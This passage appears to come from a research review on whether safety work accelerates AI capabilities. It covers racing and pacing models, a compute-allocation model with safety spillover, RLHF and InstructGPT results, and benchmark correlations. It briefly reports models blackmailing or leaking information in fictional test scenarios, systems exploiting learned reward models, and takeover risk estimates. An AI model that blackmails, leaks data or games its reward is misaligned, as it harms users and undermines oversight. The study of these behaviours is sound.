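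Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on this choice. It makes racing less dangerous, and so more tempting, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. The same temptation drives risk compensation in the other models. But faster safety progress also reduces the advantage of racing over pacing, because pacing firms can now advance faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions about risk, the second effect is at least as large as the first, so faster safety progress favours pacing.

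For example, suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1, and the hazard is 0.9 per period at any distance above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms might either race or pace. At *g* = 0.6, the limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Whether faster safety progress can always end the race depends on how the danger grows. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, both limits fall towards zero as *g* approaches 1, and any positive hazard eventually rules out racing. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms may still race even when safety moves almost as fast as the fastest development. At *g* = 0.99, racing firms move only 0.01 units further above the threshold each period, so they gain little by racing but also take on very little risk at first.

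Pacing also depends on firms being able to observe their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that secretly races for a time *L* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which can be worthwhile if firms can hide capabilities for long enough, unless the hazard is high. Outside evaluators who report on internal systems would make secret racing less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was least dangerous when nobody knew anyone's capabilities, but in their model teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn.

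### What pacing does to the arrival date

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and dangerous AI arrives when capability has risen by another 10 units. It arrives after 10 periods if they race, and after 10/*g* periods if they pace, because pacing firms advance at speed *g*. The table shows what happens when safety progress speeds up from 0.5 to 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh do not report these times, but they follow from their definition of speed.

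| What the firms do | Periods to arrival if *g* = 0.5 | Periods to arrival if *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Race in both cases | 10 | 10 |
| Pace in both cases | 20 | 16.7 |
| Race at 0.5 but pace at 0.6 | 10 | 16.7 |

Even without technical spillover, safety progress can therefore leave the arrival date unchanged, bring it forward or push it back. If the firms were already pacing, a 20 percent improvement in the safety pace brings arrival forward by 3.3 periods. If the improvement leads racing firms to pace, it delays arrival by 6.7 periods.

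For firms already pacing, a safety project always exactly meets the simple break-even condition. Capability speeds up by the same percentage as safety, and the threshold has risen by 10 units when the system arrives, however fast the firms got there. The project hurts only preparations that depend on calendar time, such as new laws, which have 3.3 fewer periods to take effect.

All this assumes that the firms know where the threshold is. If a new method makes systems look safer without making them safer, the firms may believe that the threshold is rising by 0.6 units per period when it is still rising by 0.5. They then reach the dangerous system after 16.7 periods, when safety has risen by only 8.3 units, and so unintentionally go 1.7 units past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this mistake.

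### Why laboratories race, and how much safety they give back

Pacing firms speed up because it is safe to do so, but the racing laboratories studied in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) may speed up even though it is unsafe. The paper's scenario, which Gan's work on compute allocation also uses, covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

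Gan measures the motive to race by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard before a laboratory would accept it. For the three racing laboratories, this "hurdle" is 8.3 percent a month, where 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01 in the total hazard over the period. Gan divides it into three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because money is worth more if it comes sooner.
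- The hazard externality contributes another 0.50. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it ignores much of the benefit of slowing down.
- The contest for commercial leadership contributes the remaining 7.5, because arriving before the others improves a laboratory's chance of winning.

The contest and the externality reinforce each other. If a laboratory counted all the hazard it created, the contest would add only 2.5 points to its hurdle. Because it counts only a third of that hazard, a delay must reduce the hazard three times as much to make up for the same lost advantage. The table shows the results when Gan removes these motives. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

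| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Research share of compute (percent) | Months to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| No hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| One rule for all three | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed after the externality. These figures fall to 69 and 20 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest, but assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and chose the strength that would produce that share.

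The same model gives a rough estimate of risk compensation. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, however, they raise the share to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across all the improvements Gan tests, including this one, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

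According to Gan's formula, moving from 50 to 61 percent brings arrival forward from 18 months to about 16.9. Capability research therefore speeds up by about 7 percent in response to a 25 percent increase in safety progress. The laboratories still have about 17 percent more safety knowledge than before when the capabilities arrive. A safety project with no technical spillover would meet the break-even condition by a wide margin, even after developers responded to it.

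The acceleration is much larger if the laboratories follow whichever shared research limit is best for them jointly. The same improvement in safety research then raises that limit from 0.06 to 0.22 percent. By the same formula, arrival moves up from 69 months to about 58, and the probability of catastrophe still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms, the laboratories can go faster because safety has improved, and are still safer than before.

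Racing laboratories respond less predictably. If safety research becomes a quarter less productive than in Gan's baseline, they also speed up, putting 95 percent of their compute into capability research, because waiting then adds too little safety to be worth the lost lead. The baseline produces the slowest race of the five productivity levels Gan reports. Gan's finding that better safety research makes laboratories race faster therefore holds for improvements on that baseline, but might not hold if safety research is currently less productive than Gan assumes.

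Gan seems to disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about whether safety progress encourages racing, but their models give developers different options. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay at a threshold where there is no risk, watch each other, and change speed at any time. When the threshold moves faster, they give up less by holding back. Gan's laboratories choose a research share once and have no risk-free level to stay at. Safer technology makes speed less risky for them but doesn't reduce the value of winning.

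## A model in which safety compute also speeds capability research

Gan's paper on compute allocation includes an equation for technical spillover, which the models of competing developers leave out. In Gan's model, a regulator divides one laboratory's compute among capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the probability of catastrophe within a budget and a deadline. In some versions, each unit of safety compute also contributes a little to capability research, so the regulator has to weigh the extra safety knowledge against the time lost to faster capability progress.

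### A scenario built on judgments

Gan takes the scenario from the AI Futures Project's proposal for pacing US development. The proposal has four options: a temporary pause, minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, a rule that companies may only use models at least nine months old to help with AI research, and a ceiling on the risk each company creates. The group illustrates the last option with figures given "for the sake of example". In the example, outside assessors estimate that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The risk ceiling reduces that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped.

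These figures are judgments, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also runs the model with 25, 10 and 5 percent.

The laboratory starts from the 50/5/45 split described earlier between capability research, safety research and customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and its rate of growth depends on the square root of research compute. Better models also help with research, making the same compute ten times as productive by the end. As a result, the laboratory takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three months to cover the second.

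Growing compute reduces the effect of any change in pace. If the laboratory halves its research share, it finishes only 4.1 months late, because it reaches the later stages when it has more chips. Without that growth it would finish 7.5 months late. Spillover brings the end of the takeoff forward by a smaller percentage than it speeds up research, because the laboratory reaches the later stages when it has fewer chips.

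Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory learns some things by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. To set the overall rate, Gan supposes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as before, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had attributed that reduction to a whole system of risk assessment, not to a pause. Gan acknowledges that attributing it to a pause is a modelling choice that makes safety research productive.

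### State hazard and step hazard

Gan counts both state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on treaties between rival states, Gan traces step hazard to the unknown properties of a newly trained model. The total hazard per month, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is

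hazard = (*h* + *k* × capability pace) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard at the current capability, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise with capability. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about one unit to *S*, which reduces every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Suppose a laboratory takes six months instead of three to cross some stretch of capability. If we ignore what its researchers learn, it accumulates twice as much state hazard and the same step hazard. But the researchers have three more months to learn, which lowers both kinds of hazard from then on. Without that learning, the extra state hazard would make a catastrophe more likely. Going slower could never raise the chance of a catastrophe if all the danger were step hazard.

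Gan assumes that each kind accounts for half of the danger at full speed, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months. The hazard over the full 18 months adds up to 1.39, so the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−1.39), or 25 percent.

### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Customers lose services if it comes from them. If it comes from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the laboratory could give them after the takeoff. Gan's regulator may not impose a net loss of more than 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

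If customers supply all the compute and the shares stay constant, this budget allows a safety share of 14.77 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57.68 percent. Using the same budget sooner lowers the probability to 51 percent, the figure given earlier. In that case, the laboratory puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and lowers that share to 5 percent again by the middle of the capability scale. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, and customers lose less at that stage because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

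Taking safety compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more per unit than taking it from customers, because it delays later capabilities until researchers know more. Whether this is worth the delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff. Under what Gan calls full redeployment, they can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs, and their share jumps to 95 percent when the takeoff ends. They then lose a lot from delay, so less is lost overall by taking safety compute from customers. Under no redeployment, customers can never use more than 45 percent, and less is lost by taking it from research. The two options are equal when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

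That line depends heavily on how Gan values services, which is by the square root of their quantity. With the fourth root, extra services matter so little that taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. With the three-quarters power, taking it from customers loses less value, even under no redeployment.

### The spillover term

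Without spillover, cutting or raising the research share *x* multiplies the capability pace by (*x*/*x*₀)^ε, where *x*₀ is the full-speed share of 50 percent and ε is one half. To add spillover, Gan replaces this multiplier with

((*x* + χ*s*)/(*x*₀ + χ*s*₀))^ε.

Here *s* is the safety share, *s*₀ is its full-speed value of 5 percent, and χ is how much a unit of safety compute contributes to capability research. Gan sets χ to 0.2, so five units of safety compute speed up capability research as much as one unit spent on it directly. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio for its proposed law, but Gan cites neither the project nor any other source for the value.

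Suppose the regulator keeps research at 50 percent of compute and raises safety from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers. The share that effectively goes to capability research rises from 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51 percent to 50 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 52.9 percent, a relative increase of 3.7 percent. The capability pace depends on the square root of this share, so it rises by about 1.8 percent. By Gan's equations, the takeoff then ends about six days earlier. Safety learning goes 35 percent faster, so the change easily passes the percentage test for breaking even.

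The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.05 percent without spillover, and to 58.68 percent with it. Measured by total hazard, spillover cancels about 3 percent of the benefit. That proportion would be the same if the probability at full speed were 25 percent or 5 percent, because Gan changes the probability by multiplying all hazards by the same factor.

If the extra safety compute comes from capability research, the takeoff still ends later despite spillover, because each unit moved takes away one unit of research and gives back only a fifth of a unit. With no redeployment, Gan's chosen rule cuts research to 41 percent and raises safety to 14 percent. The takeoff then ends 1.13 months late without spillover and, by the same equations, about 0.86 months late with it. The probability of catastrophe is 55.32 percent without spillover and 56.13 percent with it.

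The term measures only the effect of adding safety research. Gan divides by *x*₀ + χ*s*₀ to keep full-speed development at 18 months, so that figure already includes the spillover from the existing 5 percent. According to the equation, removing that 5 percent would delay the end of the takeoff by only about three days.

### How much spillover would cancel the benefit

Gan tries only two values of χ, 0 and 0.2, and neither the October nor the November 2026 version of the paper gives the value at which extra safety compute stops reducing risk. The results for higher values can be calculated from the published equations, which reproduce Gan's two probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point. The table keeps research at 50 percent and safety at 14.5 percent in every row. Only the probabilities in the first two rows are Gan's.

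| χ | Increase in capability pace | Months to the end of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 18.0 | 58.05% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 17.8 | 58.68% |
| 1 | 8% | 17.1 | about 61% |
| 5 | 28% | 15.4 | about 66% |
| no limit | 70% | 12.6 | about 74% |

Even if safety compute advanced capabilities as much as an equal amount of capability compute (χ = 1), the extra safety research would keep most of its benefit. No value of χ returns the probability to 75 percent.

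This is less reassuring than it looks. The capability pace has a ceiling because a high χ also increases the contribution of the original 5 percent of safety compute. At χ = 5, that 5 percent already provides a third of all effective research in the full-speed scenario, so nearly tripling it cannot triple progress. The last row also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff ends. In that row, researchers finish with about 5 percent less safety knowledge than at full speed, yet a catastrophe is slightly less likely because the laboratory spends fewer months exposed to state hazard.

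### The 5.44-point regret

The regulator has to choose the compute shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan lists 13 cases. In some, safety research is more or less productive than in the baseline, or loses part of its value against stronger models. Others include spillover or danger that continues after the takeoff. The regulator must pick one set of constant shares that meets the budget and the deadline in all 13 cases.

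For each case, regret is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the lowest probability a regulator could have reached within the same limits by knowing the case in advance. Gan looks for the shares that minimize the largest regret across the cases. Under full redeployment with the 11.5 percent budget, those shares are the 50 percent for research and 14.5 percent for safety used above. The table shows seven of the cases.

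| How safety research works | Probability at full speed | Probability under the chosen shares | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Baseline with spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Improves as total compute grows | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
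| Improves as total compute grows, with spillover | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

Spillover raises the probability of catastrophe by only 0.63 points, from 58.05 to 58.68 percent. The regret is larger, at 5.44 points, because a regulator who knew about the spillover could have brought the probability down to 53.24 percent, which is lower than the best result without any spillover.

Spillover helps this regulator because it reduces the services customers lose to safety research. Customers get better models sooner, and under full redeployment they also get the compute released at the end of the takeoff sooner. Without spillover, the 14.5 percent safety share deprives them of about 11.2 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. By Gan's equations, spillover recovers roughly a third of that loss. An informed regulator would therefore raise the safety share to about 19 percent,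 which just fits within the budget. An uninformed regulator can't risk this, because if there turned out to be no spillover, customers would lose 17 percent of their services.

Most of the regret is therefore a missed opportunity. The best policy also depends heavily on the regulator's goal. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of around 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the share to about 25 percent only after the research seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Spillover is thus a reason for the group to limit safety compute, but a reason for Gan's informed regulator to increase it. They disagree because the group wants to slow development down, whereas Gan's regulator loses part of a fixed budget whenever development is delayed.

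### Why spillover is the more useful thing to know

Under full redeployment, learning whether there is spillover would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it. Yet productivity affects the danger far more than spillover does. Under the chosen shares, the probability of catastrophe is about 31 percent if safety research is 1.5 times as productive as in the baseline, and about 97 percent if it is a quarter as productive.

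But knowing the productivity would not change what the regulator does. Without spillover, the arrival dates and the cost to customers depend only on how the laboratory divides its compute, so the regulator knows in advance which choices stay within the budget. In the cases Gan considers, the best of these choices barely changes with productivity. The regulator should spend the whole budget on safety either way. Spillover changes the cost, and so how much safety the budget allows.

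This result applies only to a regulator that must finish the takeoff and cannot delay it by more than 12 months. A government that could stop the takeoff would very much want to know whether the chance of catastrophe was 31 percent or 97 percent. Gan also assumes that the regulator could learn about spillover for free and without error, and notes that the exercise does not measure the value of studying safety productivity in general.

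Regret in percentage points also hides differences when catastrophe is nearly certain. In a case that combines spillover with safety research that is unproductive and loses value against stronger models, the regret is only 0.24 points. The chosen shares leave the probability of catastrophe at 98.06 percent, and the informed regulator can barely lower it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most important number for acceleration, χ, is an assumption. Gan applies the same value to all safety research, although a study of how a small network works and a new training method could have very different effects on capabilities. Measuring χ would require knowing how a laboratory divides its compute, and Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate of its safety share relies on rough labels covering a single week.

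The spillover results also cover only constant shares. Without spillover, Gan's best rules put most of the safety research at the start of the takeoff, but Gan does not test how they perform with spillover. An early speed-up brings forward more capabilities than a late one, so concentrating safety compute at the start could make its spillover more harmful.

In the baseline, all danger ends with the takeoff, on the reasoning that an AI able to outdo top experts could help align its successors if people still control it. This assumption favours speed, since a laboratory that finishes sooner is safe sooner. In one of the 13 cases, the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff and falls only as researchers learn more. The probability of catastrophe in that case is 99.25 percent with the chosen shares, compared with 99.98 percent at full speed. Gan does not recalibrate the case to a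 more moderate starting point, so the figures are much better evidence that the assumption matters than of how dangerous such a world would be.

Gan is the sole author of this working paper and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all of the output and takes responsibility for it. The numerical tests compare several ways of solving the same equations and give good reason to trust the arithmetic. As Gan points out, they cannot show that his assumptions about the hazards or the productivity of safety research are right.

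The model also has only one laboratory, whose compute grows at the same rate whatever it does. The laboratory earns no extra money for chips if safety research makes its products more attractive, and there are no competitors to adopt the useful methods it publishes. Spillover in the model grows with the amount of compute spent on safety, but the effect of a method such as RLHF depends much more on how many developers use it, and could be large even if the original research needed very little compute.

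## Experiments on whether alignment methods raise general capability

Gan had to assume how much safety compute helps capability research. Experiments can measure the narrower effect of one alignment method on one model, and most of the evidence is about RLHF.

### Human preferences in games and simulated robots

Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding it for success, so it needs a rule for scoring behaviour. A programmer can read the score off an Atari game, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model to provide the score. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. If the reward model gives the clips total scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the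 person prefers the first is

e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent.

To test this, the researchers hid the true score from the system and used it only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it did better than a standard method trained on the true score. Ordinary training struggles with Enduro because an untrained system rarely overtakes another car by chance, whereas people gave credit for coming close to overtaking.

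Human feedback therefore usually added little ability when programmers could already write down the goal. It mainly allowed systems to be trained on new goals. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues presented the method both as a step towards telling AI systems what people actually want and as a way to apply machine learning to more tasks. They took their learning algorithms from earlier research and noted that any suitable algorithm would do.

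### InstructGPT

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the same approach on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some prompts and rank the model's answers to others. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. They made the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three sizes.

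Contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters.

The extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. For the largest model, imitating the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

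But the reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several standard tests. In trials on the smallest model, even raising the penalty for straying from the original model to 100 times the default did not restore the lost scores. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked better, as the model kept training on next-word prediction while it learned to produce answers the contractors liked. This roughly doubled the training time and hardly changed how much the contractors preferred the model's answers.

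The table gives scores out of 100 when the prompt included worked examples. "Plain RLHF" is the version without the original text.

| Test | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Plain RLHF, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
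| Reasoning about facts and figures in a passage (DROP) | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was incomplete, as InstructGPT still scored more than four points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 when given no worked examples. It scored higher than GPT-3 on some other tests, including by 15 points on a test of judging whether a passage supports a statement. But that test has only 277 questions, and GPT-3 did worse on it with 175 billion parameters than with 6 billion, so the gain is hard to interpret.

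### Usefulness and ability

The small InstructGPT model scored 11 to 23 points below the full GPT-3 on every test in the table, yet contractors preferred its answers. Their preference evidently did not come from greater knowledge or better reading comprehension. In one example the researchers picked to show the difference, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replies with more story ideas, while the large InstructGPT starts telling the story.

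A good prompt could get some of the same behaviour out of GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make it follow instructions, and the better one reduced InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85 to 71 percent. In the formula from the 2017 experiments, those rates correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points, so an hour or two of prompt-writing closed about half the gap. GPT-3 could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but it needed more careful prompting.

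Other kinds of training could also close some of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of ordinary language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, although contractors still preferred InstructGPT to either one nearly 80 percent of the time. So capability researchers already had a partial substitute for RLHF, and it would probably have improved.

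The rest matters too, because reliability becomes a capability when a task has many steps. If an AI agent must complete ten steps in a row without an error and gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes 35 percent of its tasks. At 95 percent it finishes 60 percent of them, even though it could sometimes do all the same things at the lower rate. InstructGPT was more reliable than GPT-3 in some respects. When a task required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

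### What reasoning models took from RLHF

RLHF could also have raised capabilities by teaching developers how to run reinforcement learning on large language models. Developers now use it to train reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is one of the most detailed public accounts of this training. The paper describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that earned rewards for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems and for setting out its workings in the required format. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent during training.

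DeepSeek used simple rules to check R1-Zero's answers instead of a learned reward model, because a system in long training can find and exploit such a model's mistakes. DeepSeek was thus returning to problems with a clear score, which Christiano and colleagues had been trying to get beyond. Learning the reward from human judgments, the part of RLHF that came from alignment research, therefore played no direct role in R1-Zero's gains.

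Other parts of InstructGPT's method did carry over. Its learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. DeepSeek used a variant that keeps this limit and a penalty for straying from a reference model. The variant drops the extra network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. But PPO itself came from general research on reinforcement learning, so alignment researchers are mainly responsible for showing that it worked on large language models.

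Developers returned to learned judgments when they wanted more than correct answers. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage of training R1. For Kimi K2, a 2025 model meant for agents that use software tools, the Chinese company Moonshot AI combined automatic checks with a model that compares pairs of answers against written criteria. These examples don't show how much later reasoning models would have arrived without RLHF. Developers would have had the algorithms and the checkable problems, but less experience combining them with language models.

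It is also unclear how much new ability this training creates. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that longer training let a model solve some problems that the original never solved, so Yue and colleagues' result may not hold when models are trained for longer.

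### Safety scores that rise with capability

Another approach is to compare many finished models and see whether the more capable ones also look safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests that best separated the models. This single capability score captured about 71 percent of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall tendency toward either.

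| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated confidence, by Brier score | 0.96 |
| Answering questions about long documents (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of stated confidence, by calibration error | 0.20 |
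| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |

Of the 13 main measures of alignment, ethics, bias and truthfulness that Ren and colleagues report for language models, seven have a correlation above 0.6 with general capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so those seven would measure capability nearly as well as ordinary capability tests do. A company could therefore report better safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

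The two rows on stated confidence show that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. When a well-calibrated model states 70 percent confidence, it is right 70 percent of the time. Calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy, but the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that learns more facts can therefore improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

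### Why these correlations do not measure spillover

The high correlations between scores on alignment and capability tests would appear even if alignment research had no effect on capabilities, since larger models know more and so do better on both. MT-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.80 with training compute. Some of the best models without chat training also beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so preference training isn't necessary for a high score.

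A low correlation would not rule out spillover either. If every developer adopted an alignment method that made its models more capable by the same amount, the models' ranking would not change and the correlation would stay the same. Measuring the correlation would therefore miss the acceleration, even if it were very large.

Correlations can also shift when researchers add more models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this in an audit of benchmarks for AI agents. The audit measured capability with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had classed GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

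The audit measured safety by how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.44 with capability, so more capable models tended to behave worse. In an extended set of 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the weakening may be due to chance. But the larger sample gives little reason to think that capability makes this behaviour much better or worse.

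Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in data and training methods. Wang and colleagues had at least four models from each of six organisations. Within these organisations, some correlations were positive and others negative, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The average was +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers, as one would expect if developers' choices affect safety separately from capability. Wang and colleagues caution that these results do not establish causation, because each organisation contributed only a few models and exam questions may miss the skills that agents need.

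The audit is consistent with *Safetywashing*, which had also found that more capable models could behave worse on some measures. It also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Scores on two of the agent-safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

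### Measuring both effects of a method

Researchers have to vary a method to find out whether it causes spillover. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to report how much a method advances the safety goal it was designed for, and whether it can be used to increase general capability, as judged by results such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. They call an increase in capability that comes as a side effect a "capabilities externality".

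Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Image-recognition models usually get better at this as they become more accurate, so a new method that improves both may make models no safer than ordinary progress would have. But some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika mean methods like these when they recommend improving the balance between safety and capability.

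They are more suspicious of training on user preferences. They argue that people prefer smarter assistants, so learning to satisfy those preferences can amount to becoming more intelligent in general. The InstructGPT results give this only limited support. The model made up less information than GPT-3 and produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was more toxic when asked to be offensive. On standard capability tests, the largest version showed a mixture of small gains and losses. RLHF therefore appears to have had little spillover into general capability if judged only by those tests, but a lot if judged by customers' preferences.

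Two experiments could disagree about whether an alignment method made a model more capable, and both could be right about what they measured. A fairer test of ability would compare the model before and after alignment training with each version at its best, which means giving the original a good prompt and several attempts. A separate test of reliability would show how often each version succeeds on the first attempt.

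Even good measurements of one model would not show whether a method meets the break-even condition, which also depends on how many developers adopt the method and how soon they would have found a substitute. The second measurement is hard to make because a safety team can test only the uses it has thought of, and others may replace the reward, enlarge the training run and get a very different result.

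### From interpretability to a new architecture

Some safety work would pass this test easily and still help capability research. Interpretability researchers can study a finished network without changing its capabilities, but their findings may help someone else design a more capable one.

A documented example involves *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. It concerns transformers, the type of model behind most language models, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier parts of a text. Olsson and colleagues described components of transformers, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. They argued that induction heads account for much of a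 transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

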